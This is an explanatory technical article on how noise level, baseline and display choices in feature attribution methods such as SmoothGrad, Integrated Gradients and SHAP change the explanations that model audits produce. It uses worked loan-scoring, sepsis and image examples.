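# How smoothing, baseline and masking choices change attribution explanations in model audits

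## What attributions are and why audits use them

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining single outputs of a machine-learning model. An attribution is a list of scores, one for each part of the input, representing how much that part contributed to the output. These parts, called features, may be pixels in a photograph, words in a letter or entries on a loan application. Auditors use these techniques because nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from a modern model. A neural network may have millions of numerical weights, and they aren't labelled with concepts such as income.

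Suppose a bank uses such a model to score loan applications and refuses an applicant whose form listed income, debts, missed payments and postcode. An auditor reviewing the refusal wants to know whether the output depended on something it should not have, such as a protected feature like sex, or a postcode that acts as a proxy for ethnic origin. Similarly, an auditor at a skin clinic might worry that a network flags a mole as suspicious because of the ruler next to it in the photograph. An attribution offers an answer, but the answer depends partly on choices the auditor made before running the method. If the postcode's score comes out near zero, the bank has a reassuring explanation, meaning one in which the feature of concern appears unimportant. With other choices, the score might not have been near zero.

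Attributions also answer only part of the auditor's question. They score only the features the model receives, so if the form has no box for sex, sex gets no score, however well the other entries predict it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) also distinguish attribution from causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if somebody intervened on the feature. They argue that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen point of comparison, and that these are causal only under assumptions that users rarely state.

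### The gradient, and where it fails

A model can be written as a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a number, such as a risk of default. The gradient of f is the list of its slopes, ∂f/∂x₁ to ∂f/∂x_d. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the gradient as a local approximation of the feature coefficients, meaning that close to x, the model behaves almost like a weighted sum with the slopes as weights. For an image, colouring each pixel by the size of its slope produces a heatmap called a saliency map.

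A model that really is a weighted sum shows how people read a gradient as importance, and what they can miss. In Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, the example is a formula for an investor's capital after ten years,

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so x₂ looks nearly ten times as important. Now let the investor have put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂. Of the final $115,000, x₁ produced $105,000 and x₂ produced $10,000 (the paper misprints this last figure as $1,000). Multiplying each slope by its input has reversed the order.

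Both rankings are correct. The gradient helps decide where to put the next dollar, while the products account for the money already invested. Ancona and colleagues call the first local attribution and the second global attribution. An auditor who asks what a refusal depended on usually wants global attribution, which always involves a comparison, in this case with an investor who put in nothing.

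Ancona and colleagues prove that five common attribution methods give identical scores for a linear model when they all use zero as the point of comparison. Once features interact or the output levels off, the methods can give different scores, because a single number per feature is too little to describe what the model does.

Levelling off causes a problem called saturation. Suppose the bank's risk score rises by 0.2 with each missed payment up to a maximum of 1, so that f(x) = min(0.2x, 1). For an applicant with eight missed payments, the score is 1 and the gradient is 0, because one payment more or less wouldn't change the score. Yet with no missed payments the score would have been 0. An auditor who relied only on the gradient would report that missed payments played no part. If the feature were a deprivation index for the applicant's postcode instead, saturation would hide the effect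 of a proxy for a protected feature.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, list two more faults of the raw gradient. On images it tends to be too noisy for people to interpret, and it can jump suddenly where the network's function has a kink. Researchers invented further methods largely to fix these faults. All of these methods require the user to make choices, which the plain gradient hardly does.

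### Settings

SmoothGrad makes gradient attributions less noisy by averaging the gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added, so someone must choose how much noise to add. Integrated Gradients compares the input with a reference input, called the baseline, so someone must decide what a neutral applicant or an empty image looks like. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP remove parts of the input and record how the output changes, so someone must choose which parts to remove together and what to replace them with.

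Bansal and colleagues make this explicit by writing an attribution as a function of three things,

a = A(f, x, H),

where f is the model, x is the input and H is the set of hyperparameters. The plainer word is settings: a setting is any choice the user of an attribution method makes that neither the model nor the input fixes. Some settings look too dull to mention in an audit report, such as the number of noisy copies or the seed of the random number generator. They belong in H all the same. Bansal and colleagues show LIME producing different heatmaps of one prediction when they changed nothing but the seed.

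A small example from Sarpong and Commey suggests that different values of H can give different scores without any of them being a mistake. Suppose a model multiplies two features, f = x₁·x₂, and both equal 1, so the output is 1. With (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of ½. With (1, 0) as the baseline, it gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1, because x₁ already equals 1 at the baseline and only x₂ has to change. The model, prediction and method are the same in both runs, and the arithmetic is correct in each.

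This happens because a model with d features has d unknown scores but only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many lists of scores would fit, as Wang and colleagues point out. Researchers reduce the options by imposing axioms. The best known is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. Both answers in the multiplication example satisfy completeness. Wang and colleagues warn that such axioms may not be enough to guarantee a meaningful explanation.

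There is also no known correct attribution to check the result against. Ancona and colleagues note that when an attribution looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the model or the method is at fault, and that people then tend to favour the explanation closest to what they expected. This is a problem in audits because an auditor who expects the bank's model to rely on income will find a heatmap that highlights income convincing, whether or not it is accurate.

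### Four reasons why two explanations can differ

The formula A(f, x, H) helps separate findings that are easy to confuse, because each part can change while the others stay fixed.

If only H, the method's settings, changes while the applicant, the model and the refusal stay the same, any difference in the explanation is sensitivity to settings. This variation matters so much for the honesty of an audit because it comes entirely from choices made by the person running the method.

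An attribution's sensitivity to the input is how much it changes when the input x changes slightly. Bansal and colleagues measured this by adding faint random noise to 1,735 photographs and comparing the gradient maps before and after. They tested both ordinary image classifiers and "robust" ones, which had been trained to ignore tiny malicious changes to pixels. The average rank correlation between a photograph's two maps was about 36 times as high for the robust classifiers as for the ordinary ones. An explanation that changes a lot when the input changes slightly may therefore accurately reflect a sensitive model rather than a fault in the attribution method.

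Retraining changes f. A bank that refits its model every few months may end up with two versions that perform equally well but rely on different features, and their attributions should then differ. Bansal and colleagues compared the gradient maps of an ordinary and a robust version of one image network, ResNet-50, and found an average similarity of 0.239 on a scale where identical maps score 1. The two models were very different, with accuracies of about 76% and 56%, so low similarity is desirable. High similarity can also be a bad sign. Earlier work that they review found that some methods produce much the same map after the network's weights are randomised, which suggests that those maps followed the edges in the picture.

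Two attribution methods applied to the same prediction often disagree. Sarpong and Commey think this is mostly because the methods have different built-in assumptions about what to compare with and what it means for a feature to be absent. Whether a change counts as a new method or a new setting depends partly on naming. Ancona and colleagues prove that one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through a network layer by layer, is the same calculation as gradient times input in networks built from the most common type of unit. Occlusion with small grey patches can highlight different parts of a picture than occlusion with large ones, even though both have the same name. An auditor who wants a different explanation can therefore get one by changing either the method or its settings.

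### Who chooses, and what they want

The provider, the organisation that built or runs the model, is often the first to choose how attributions are computed. It has the model, the data and the staff, and it wants to keep the model in use. It can also keep much of this information from outsiders. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a December 2025 public record from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, describes a model that flags requests for advance benefit payments as likely fraud. The department reports "minimal concerns of discrimination" and refers readers to its own statistical fairness analysis, but withholds the model's architecture and training data under a freedom-of-information exemption. The record contains no attributions, and an outsider could not recompute them if it did.

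An auditor paid by the provider has mixed motives. A reputation for rigour is worth money, but so is the next contract, and the provider usually supplies the data and computer access needed for the audit. The auditor can please the client without falsifying anything by choosing, among several settings that a colleague would accept, the one that gives the least alarming result.

Independent examiners, such as journalists, academics and some regulators, have more reason to look for problems. They also have an incentive to find them, since a finding of discrimination makes a better story than a finding of none. Their main difficulty is access. For the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues spent two years pursuing the training data, model file and code behind a system that scores welfare recipients for fraud risk, based partly on the languages they speak. Without the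 model file, an examiner cannot compute gradients. An examiner who can only submit inputs and read outputs has to use methods that remove features. These methods need replacement values, and the natural source is the training data, which the provider holds.

### A sepsis score with its settings on file

In April 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, Prenosis software that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software feeds up to 22 measurements into a random forest, which averages 1,000 decision trees, and returns a score from 0 to 100. Beside the score, clinicians see which measurements raised or lowered the estimated risk, according to SHAP.

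The settings are public in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, an online copy of the FDA's decision summary. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the patient's score and the mean score in the training data. The software estimates each contribution from the same data, using 100 rounds of random sampling and a fixed seed. Many applicants may provide less detail. MedTech Intelligence's *If Your AI Can’t Explain Itself, Can FDA Authorize It?* describes weak submissions that give explainability a few lines, such as a single statement that the developer used SHAP.

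The choice of comparison group can change whether a factor appears to raise or lower a patient's risk. A sample screen in the summary lists an age of 56 among the factors lowering the patient's risk, which makes sense given the comparison group. The tool's developers, Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, report in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* that the 2,366 patients in the training data had a mean age of 64, that all were suspected of having an infection and that 32% had sepsis. Compared with them, a 56-year-old is fairly young. If the comparison group were healthy thirty-year-olds, the same age would quite possibly appear among the factors raising the risk, with no change to the model or the patient.

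Bhargava and colleagues also used SHAP to describe the model as a whole. The most influential inputs, on average across the training patients, were procalcitonin (a blood marker of bacterial infection), breathing rate and systolic blood pressure. A doctor would find that list sensible, and this sort of evidence reassures reviewers.

The conditions that the FDA (2024) attached to the authorisation require the manufacturer to test whether outputs are reproducible when the inputs shift slightly, study what happens when measurements are missing, and give users the information they need to interpret the output. No condition covers the choice of comparison data or the number of sampling rounds for SHAP.

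In a later study, *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed real, de-identified cases to 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians. They interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, and all 30 preferred the display with the values to the one without. Watson had also worked on the validation study, so the test was not independent, though the margin is too wide for that to matter much. The study shows that these clinicians can read SHAP values. They would presumably have read values computed from a different comparison group just as well, and liked them as much.

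## How added noise changes a gradient map

SmoothGrad, the usual remedy for a speckled gradient map, averages the gradients of nearby images. To motivate this, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually added a small random perturbation to a photograph and tracked the gradients for one pixel's red, green and blue values. These changed sharply, even though a person could not tell the first image from the last and the network classified every image along the way correctly. If a gradient can change that much between indistinguishable images, its value at any one of them means little, and an average over nearby images should be more informative.

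Smilkov and colleagues offer this as a conjecture. The speckle might instead accurately reflect a network that relies on scattered pixels, in which case smoothing removes correct information about the network.

### The algorithm and its two settings

SmoothGrad takes four steps:

1. Choose a noise level σ and a number of copies n.
2. Make n copies of the input, and add to every feature of every copy a fresh random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
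3. Compute the gradient of the model's output at each noisy copy.
4. Average the n gradients, feature by feature.

As a formula,

SG(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + εᵢ), with εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²I).

For images, Smilkov and colleagues state σ as a share of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. They tested Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs and found that 10% to 20% noise gave the best balance between a sharp map and a recognisable object. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies. They judged these results by eye and note that the ideal noise level depends on the image.

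The 2017 recommendation is still in use. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) cites it, along with its own trial pictures, for its choice of 5% to 20% noise and about 50 copies. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 20 copies and σ = 0.1. How much noise that σ represents depends on the input range. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it is 10% noise. But Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, give a range of −2.12 to 2.64 for normalised ImageNet pixels, and on that scale it is only about 2%. An audit record therefore needs both σ and the input range to specify the noise level.

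Raising n, the number of noisy copies averaged, reduces random error, which is the variation between runs with different seeds. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) shows that the error in averages of this kind shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many copies halve it. Raising σ, the noise level, changes the quantity that the average approaches. If that quantity differs between σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, averaging more copies won't make the two runs agree.

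### The gradient of a blurred model

That target has an exact description. Define a blurred model whose output at x is the original model's average output over noisy copies of x:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Now nudge feature i by a small amount h and see how the blurred output changes. Write eᵢ for a step of size 1 in that feature alone. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so

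[f_σ(x + h·eᵢ) − f_σ(x)] / h = E{ [f(x + ε + h·eᵢ) − f(x + ε)] / h }.

As h shrinks to zero, the left side becomes the slope of the blurred model and the right side becomes the average slope of the original model over the noisy copies. SmoothGrad estimates this average slope. Sarpong and Commey give the conditions under which the limit and the average can be exchanged. The main one is that the gradient must not grow too fast far from x.

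SmoothGrad computes the ordinary gradient of the blurred model f_σ, but the bank decides loans with f. Whether that gradient is informative about f depends on how wide the blur is compared with the details of f that matter. Completeness can't be used as a check here either, because smoothed gradients do not generally add up to a difference between two outputs.

### A worked example

Take a model with two features,

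f = x₁ + 0.2·sin(10·x₂),

and an input with x₂ = 0. The output rises steadily with x₁ and ripples gently with x₂. The raw gradient is (1, 2), so x₂ ranks first.

The slope in x₁ is 1 everywhere, so noise does not change it. The slope in x₂ is 2·cos(10·x₂). Averaging that cosine over normal noise centred on zero multiplies it by exp(−50σ²), so the smoothed score for x₂ is 2·exp(−50σ²). At σ = 0.1 this score is about 1.21, and x₂ still ranks first. At σ = 0.3 it is about 0.02, and x₁ ranks first. The order flips where 2·exp(−50σ²) = 1, near σ = 0.118.

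One variant of the method averages the slopes with their signs, while some users average the absolute values. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares, and VarGrad computes the variance across the noisy copies. The table gives the exact scores for the same model and input.

| Quantity reported | x₁, with noise | x₂, σ = 0.1 | x₂, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average slope, with sign | 1 | 1.21 | 0.02 |
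| Average absolute slope | 1 | 1.39 | 1.27 |
| Average squared slope | 1 | 2.27 | 2.00 |
| Variance of the slope | 0 | 0.80 | 2.00 |

At σ = 0.3, x₁ scores far higher than x₂ in the first row, but x₂ still ranks first in the second. In the last row, x₁ scores zero because its slope never varies. The name SmoothGrad doesn't identify which row an auditor has computed, because the 2017 formula averages signed slopes, while Sarpong and Commey average their absolute values and point out that this version is not the gradient of any blurred model. Taking the absolute value after averaging gives x₂ a score of 0.02, while taking it before gives 1.27.

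Each of these answers correctly describes a different aspect of the function. The raw gradient describes tiny steps. Raising x₂ from 0 to 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, twice as much as the same step in x₁. The signed average at σ = 0.3 describes the trend over a wider stretch, where the output has almost no trend in x₂ because every rise is followed by an equal fall. The average absolute slope describes how steep the surface typically is nearby, whether it rises or falls.

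These differences can be serious in an audit. Suppose x₂ is a deprivation index for the applicant's postcode. The signed average at σ = 0.3 gives x₂ a score near zero, which is accurate about the trend but badly misleading as evidence that postcode plays no part. Two applicants who differ only in x₂, at 0.157 and −0.157, receive outputs 0.4 apart, as much as a difference of 0.4 in x₁ would produce.

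More noise can also reveal a feature. In the earlier example, the risk score min(0.2x, 1) is saturated for the applicant with eight missed payments, so the raw gradient is 0. A noisy copy has a slope of 0.2 whenever the noise takes it below five payments. With σ = 1 that almost never happens, and the smoothed gradient is about 0.0003. With σ = 3 it happens about 16% of the time, and the smoothed gradient is 0.032. Neither a large σ nor a small one is therefore always the cautious choice for an auditor.

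Averaging a limited number of noisy copies also adds random error. At σ = 0.1 the exact signed average ranks x₂ first, but with only ten copies about one run in five would rank x₁ first. With 50 copies, about one in twenty would. Binder and colleagues use a standard inequality to find how many copies guarantee a given accuracy. For slopes between −2 and 2, as here, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.2 with 95% confidence takes 738 copies. This number covers the worst case, and most runs would be that accurate with far fewer, but 50 copies is still not many when two scores are close.

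If a model is a weighted sum, its gradient is the same list of weights everywhere, so smoothing returns that list for any σ, n or seed. In a logistic regression, a common form of credit scorecard, the gradient is the list of weights multiplied by one number that depends on the input. Smoothing changes that number, which rescales all the scores together without changing their order. The choice of σ becomes a problem only for models whose output curves differently along different features.

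### Stability against fidelity

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, studied how the noise level σ affects stability and fidelity. They call a map stable if it changes little when the network is retrained on different examples from the same source, and a smoothed map faithful if it stays close to the raw one. They prove an upper limit on instability that falls as σ grows, and an upper limit on the loss of fidelity that rises in proportion to σ.

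The limit on instability is a weak guarantee because it applies to the distance between two maps without adjusting for the size of their scores. Heavy smoothing can shrink the scores, as it shrank 2 to 0.02 in the example, and two maps with tiny scores are close together even if they highlight different features.

Their experiments compared maps of the same test images from two ResNet-50 image networks trained on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs. To measure overlap regardless of scale, they took the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each map and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. The average was 0.061 for raw gradients and 0.122 after smoothing with 15% noise and 100 copies, so smoothing doubled the overlap but the two networks' top pixels were still mostly different. Structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look on which identical maps score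 1, rose from 0.163 to 0.227. Similarity fell in a few comparisons, including from 0.872 to 0.846 for Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network.

Fidelity here means closeness to the raw gradient, which Ye and Farnia treat as the original. It differs from faithfulness because a raw gradient can itself misrepresent what the output depends on. For the applicant with eight missed payments, low fidelity would be an improvement. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) describe a similar drawback in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They say methods such as Grad-CAM get smooth maps by explaining a surrogate for the network, and they define and measure an "explanation gap" between the surrogate and the network.

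How much stability matters depends on what the map is for. Ye and Farnia suggest that a scientist who wants to learn about a disease from eye scans needs maps that stay much the same after retraining, while an engineer who wants to know why one network made one mistake needs a map that is faithful to that network. An audit is much closer to the engineer's case, since a model that has started to use postcode after retraining should get a different map.

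### Noise outside the valid range

Adding noise to a nearly white pixel can push it past white, to a value that no photograph contains. Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens in 1,000 ImageNet images, using 20% noise and 50 noisy copies of each image. It affected every image and about 12.6% of individual pixel values. They argue that the network's gradients at such values are meaningless and leave a residue in the map that averaging more copies cannot remove.

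Their remedy, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own σ, in proportion to its distance from the nearer end of the range. At their recommended 95% confidence level, σ is that distance divided by about 2.24. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets a σ of 0.22, a dark pixel at 0.1 gets 0.045, and a pure black pixel gets 0. This keeps nearly all the noise within bounds, but it also makes the amount of smoothing depend on brightness. In the skin clinic's photograph, the black markings on the ruler would get raw gradients, while the mid-tone skin around them would get heavily smoothed ones.

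AdaptGrad maps scored better than SmoothGrad maps on sparseness, which measures how concentrated a map's scores are. For one network, AdaptGrad scored 0.561, the raw gradient 0.542 and SmoothGrad 0.533. A concentrated map is easier to read, but concentration is weak evidence that the map is right. Zhou and colleagues concede that the confidence level is still an empirical choice.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) instead describes SmoothGrad with every noisy image kept between 0 and 1. Clipping the values or redrawing any noise that pushes them out of range would achieve this. With either method, the noise near the limits is no longer normally distributed, so the average is no longer exactly the gradient of the blurred model above. Even with its values in range, a photograph covered in random speckle is still an out-of-distribution input for a network trained on clean photographs.

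The problem is worse with application forms. Noise turns a column that records sex as 0 or 1 into values such as 0.37 or 1.2, which never appear in the training data. The model's gradient at those values may be a chance result of training.

### The same scores without gradients

An outside auditor without access to gradients can still use LIME, which samples inputs near the one being explained, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that a version of LIME for continuous features gives the same explanation, in expectation, as SmoothGrad.

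Their version, C-LIME, draws its samples from the same normal distribution as SmoothGrad and fits an ordinary weighted sum by least squares. It drops three parts of standard LIME: the weighting of samples by distance, the sorting of continuous features into bins and the penalty for complicated fits. With enough samples, both methods give feature i the score

cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²,

where a is a random noisy copy of the input and cov is the covariance, which measures how far the feature and the output rise and fall together. For the sine example the formula gives 2·exp(−50σ²) once more, this time without anybody differentiating anything.

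In this version of LIME, the width of the neighbourhood is the same setting as the noise level σ in SmoothGrad. If both methods use the same σ, agreement between them does not independently confirm a result. An apparent disagreement when they use different values may be due only to the difference in σ.

Agarwal and colleagues checked the theorem on small neural networks for three datasets, including one of 10,503 Polish companies, some of which went bankrupt. SmoothGrad and C-LIME gave similar scores after about 100 samples, and on the bankruptcy data they converged faster when σ was smaller. Under the theoretical guarantees, the number of samples C-LIME needs grows faster than the number of features, while the number SmoothGrad needs grows only with its logarithm. An examiner without access to gradients could therefore use C-LIME on a 15-column application form, but would need far more samples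 for a photograph with 150,000 colour values.

The same paper shows that smoothing makes explanations less sensitive to small changes in the input. The scores can change no faster than the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, so doubling σ halves this limit. The researchers dropped categorical columns from their data to fit the theory, and protected features such as sex and ethnic origin are usually categorical.

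### Rules for choosing σ

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) explains why σ has so much influence by treating the model's output as a sum of waves. Taking the slope multiplies each wave by its frequency, so fast ripples dominate the raw gradient even when they are shallow. This is why the ripple of height 0.2 in the example had a slope of 2. Noise has the opposite effect and flattens the fast ripples first. Together, the two effects favour a middle band of frequencies, and σ determines where that band lies. In the signed average at x₂ = 0, a ripple of the form sin(k·x₂) gets the most weight when k = 1/σ. A user who picks σ = 0.1 is therefore, probably unknowingly, giving the most weight to ripples about as fast as the one in the example.

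They also prove that SmoothGrad-Squared can reverse its ranking of inputs as σ changes. In the table above, x₂ leads at both noise levels, but the order does reverse if the ripple's height is 0.12 instead of 0.2. The squared scores without noise are then 1 for x₁ and 1.44 for x₂. Once σ passes about 0.07, the score for x₂ drops below 1, and it levels off at 0.72.

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose two remedies for this inconsistency, both of which replace choosing σ by eye. One selects, for each image or dataset, the σ whose filter best matches the frequencies present in the model. The other, SpectralLens, averages the squared slopes over many values of σ, from 0 to 1 in their experiments. The first depends on how a good match is defined. They say it means recovering the most information, whether or not a person would find that information relevant. The second requires choosing how much weight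 to give each σ.

Other proposals choose the noise level by different criteria. In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) tune the noise separately for each image. The user can tune for a smoother map or for one whose top regions lower the model's score most when replaced with random values. In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) describe a related method that averages a model's output over noisy inputs. One version uses the largest σ that keeps the average score for the target class at or above 95% of its value for the clean image.

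The 95% rule permits only noise that the model tolerates, but in the sine example it would allow any σ for SmoothGrad. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the output is 1, and the average output stays at 1 however strong the noise, because the ripple's ups and downs cancel. The rule would therefore allow the signed score for x₂ to fall to zero.

None of these rules is wrong, but they could easily give different values of σ for the same photograph, and each has its own threshold or target. They are useful mainly because a user can commit to one before seeing any maps.

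### Display choices

Smilkov and colleagues remark that the way the averaged values are turned into a picture can have a large effect on the impression a map gives. Several of the choices in this step change the ranking of pixels, so they count as settings too.

A gradient map can keep the sign of each value or show only its absolute value. Smilkov and colleagues found signs informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard collection. They preferred absolute values for photographs, because a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one can have gradients of opposite sign even though both support the label "ball".

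Whether pixels are ranked by absolute or only positive attribution scores can decide which method looks better. Murphy and Shrestha evaluated maps by measuring how a ResNet-50's output changed as they restored and removed pixels in order of importance. When they ranked pixels by absolute score, SmoothGrad got 0.165 and Integrated Gradients got 0.080. When they kept only the positive scores, SmoothGrad dropped to 0.020, while Integrated Gradients barely changed, at 0.076.

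Colour images also require a choice of how to combine each pixel's red, green and blue scores. Murphy and Shrestha add the scores with their signs, so a pixel with scores of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 gets zero and disappears from the map, although the model responds to two of its colours. Adding the absolute values would give 1, and taking the largest would give 0.5.

A few pixels usually have far larger scores than the rest, so a map drawn to scale would look almost black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap scores at the 99th percentile, as do Goh and colleagues. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, the cap gives about 500 pixels the same maximum brightness. If a 100-pixel patch of ruler had scores ten times as high as anything on the mole, the capped map could show the ruler and the mole as equally bright. Goh and colleagues also rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, which makes a map of very weak scores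 look as vivid as a map of strong ones.

Finally, some users multiply the gradient by the pixel values. The result tends to look sharper, partly because the edges of the photograph show through. It also gives every pixel with a value of 0 a score of 0. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a black ball on a white background. If 0 stands for black, the map can never highlight the ball. If the software has shifted the pixel values so that 0 stands for an average colour, the ball can reappear, but pixels of that average colour vanish. Multiplying by the pixel values in effect compares the picture with a baseline in which every value is 0, so it changes more than the map's presentation.

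## What the choice of baseline changes

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which explicitly compares the input with a baseline that the user chooses. Most later work on baselines starts from this method.

### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated Gradients draws a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along it. Feature i gets the score

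IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The integral is the average slope of f with respect to feature i along the path from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). The factor in front is the change in feature i along that path. Their product is the change in output attributed to feature i, and these changes add up across all features to f(x) − f(x′), as completeness requires.

Averaging the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input deals with saturation. In the earlier example, the risk score is min(0.2x, 1) and the applicant has eight missed payments. With a baseline of zero missed payments, the slope is 0.2 for the first five-eighths of the path and 0 after that, so it averages 0.125. Multiplying this by the distance of 8 gives missed payments an attribution of 1, whereas the raw gradient gave 0.

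Software replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, with k running from 1 to m.

The number of steps is also a setting, but users can check it using completeness. For the applicant above, one step gives a score of 0, four steps give 0.8 and fifty give 0.992, and the correct total is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise users to compare the sum with the correct total and add steps if the gap is too large.

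This check tests only the arithmetic, and any baseline passes it with enough steps. If the baseline is an applicant with six missed payments, both outputs are already at the maximum of 1, missed payments score 0, and the attributions still sum to the difference between the outputs.

Sundararajan and colleagues had two requirements for the baseline. The network's output for the baseline should be close to zero, so that users can read the attribution scores as shares of the output and ignore the baseline. The baseline should also contain no signal. Otherwise, someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" was zero, then use it as the baseline for a picture of an elephant. The attribution would then partly describe the altered microscope. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image. They think random noise would also work, but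 black may give cleaner edges.

These requirements suit a network that recognizes objects, because an empty picture contains no object. A loan application has no obvious empty version, since zero is a possible income and every code in the sex column stands for a group of people.

### Why a matching value scores zero

If the baseline and the input have the same value on feature i, then xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0. The formula multiplies the average slope by this difference, so the feature scores zero no matter how the model uses it.

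A linear loan score shows what this can do to an audit. Let

s = x₁ − 2x₂,

where x₁ is income above the bank's minimum, in tens of thousands of pounds, and x₂ is a protected feature with the value 0 or 1. The bank approves applicants who score above 0. An applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 scores −1, and the bank refuses. With x₂ = 0 the same person would have scored 1 and got the loan, so the protected feature decided the outcome.

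| Baseline (x₁, x₂) | Output for the baseline | Score for income | Score for protected feature | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Completeness holds in every row, but it constrains only the sum of the attributions. With the baseline (0, 1), the penalty of 2 moves into the baseline's output, which is now −2. An auditor who looked at that output might ask why an applicant with no income above the minimum scores −2 instead of 0, but nothing in the attribution would prompt them to check it.

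The problem with the baseline (2, 1) is harder to detect because it passes both the near-zero check and the completeness check. Its output is zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and the scores add up to −1, as they do with (0, 0). But the explanation now attributes the whole refusal to low income, which is falsely reassuring because the decision depended on a protected feature.

The axioms behind the method allow a feature the model uses to score zero when its value matches the baseline. One axiom requires a non-zero score when the input and baseline differ in a single feature and their outputs differ, but it doesn't apply to a feature on which they agree. Another requires a score of zero for any feature the model ignores, and readers naturally reverse that rule and take zero to mean that the model ignored the feature. When a feature's value matches the baseline, "not tested"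 would be a more accurate entry in the report than "0".

### The same decisions from shifted inputs

Changing how a database stores a feature can have the same effect. Suppose the bank recodes the protected feature from 0 and 1 to −1 and 0, and changes its formula to s = x₁ − 2x₂ − 2 to compensate. Every applicant's score and decision stay the same, as do all the slopes. But the refused applicant's value is now 0 instead of 1, so an auditor who uses an all-zero baseline gets an attribution of −2 for the protected feature under the old coding and 0 under the new one.

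In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans and colleagues (2017) added a constant to every input of an image network and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel it. The original and adjusted networks then gave the same output for every picture, so any difference between their attributions had to come from the attribution method. Plain gradients were the same for both networks, but Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gave different attributions. In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) read the result as evidence that the zero baseline is unreliable and that the baseline has to suit the task.

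This problem comes from assuming that zero is neutral just because it is zero. Defining the baseline by what it means, such as "black" or "the other group", avoids it. When the coding changes, the number that stands for the other group changes too, so the score stays at −2.

### Common baselines and what they hide

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example. A model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a reading of 0, which would be fatal. An all-zero baseline is meant to represent "no information", but here it equals the patient's fatal reading, so blood sugar gets a score of 0 in the explanation of why the model considers the patient at high risk.

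In the same way, a baseline of any single colour hides pixels of that colour. A black baseline hides black objects, like the black ball earlier, and Sturmfels and colleagues show a map of a killer whale that leaves out the whale's black parts. In the skin clinic's photograph, the black markings on the ruler would score zero with a black baseline, and the mole would score low. If a mole pixel has a brightness of 0.1, the surrounding skin has 0.7 and the average slopes are equal, the skin scores seven times as high. A white baseline restores the markings but hides the white body of the ruler.

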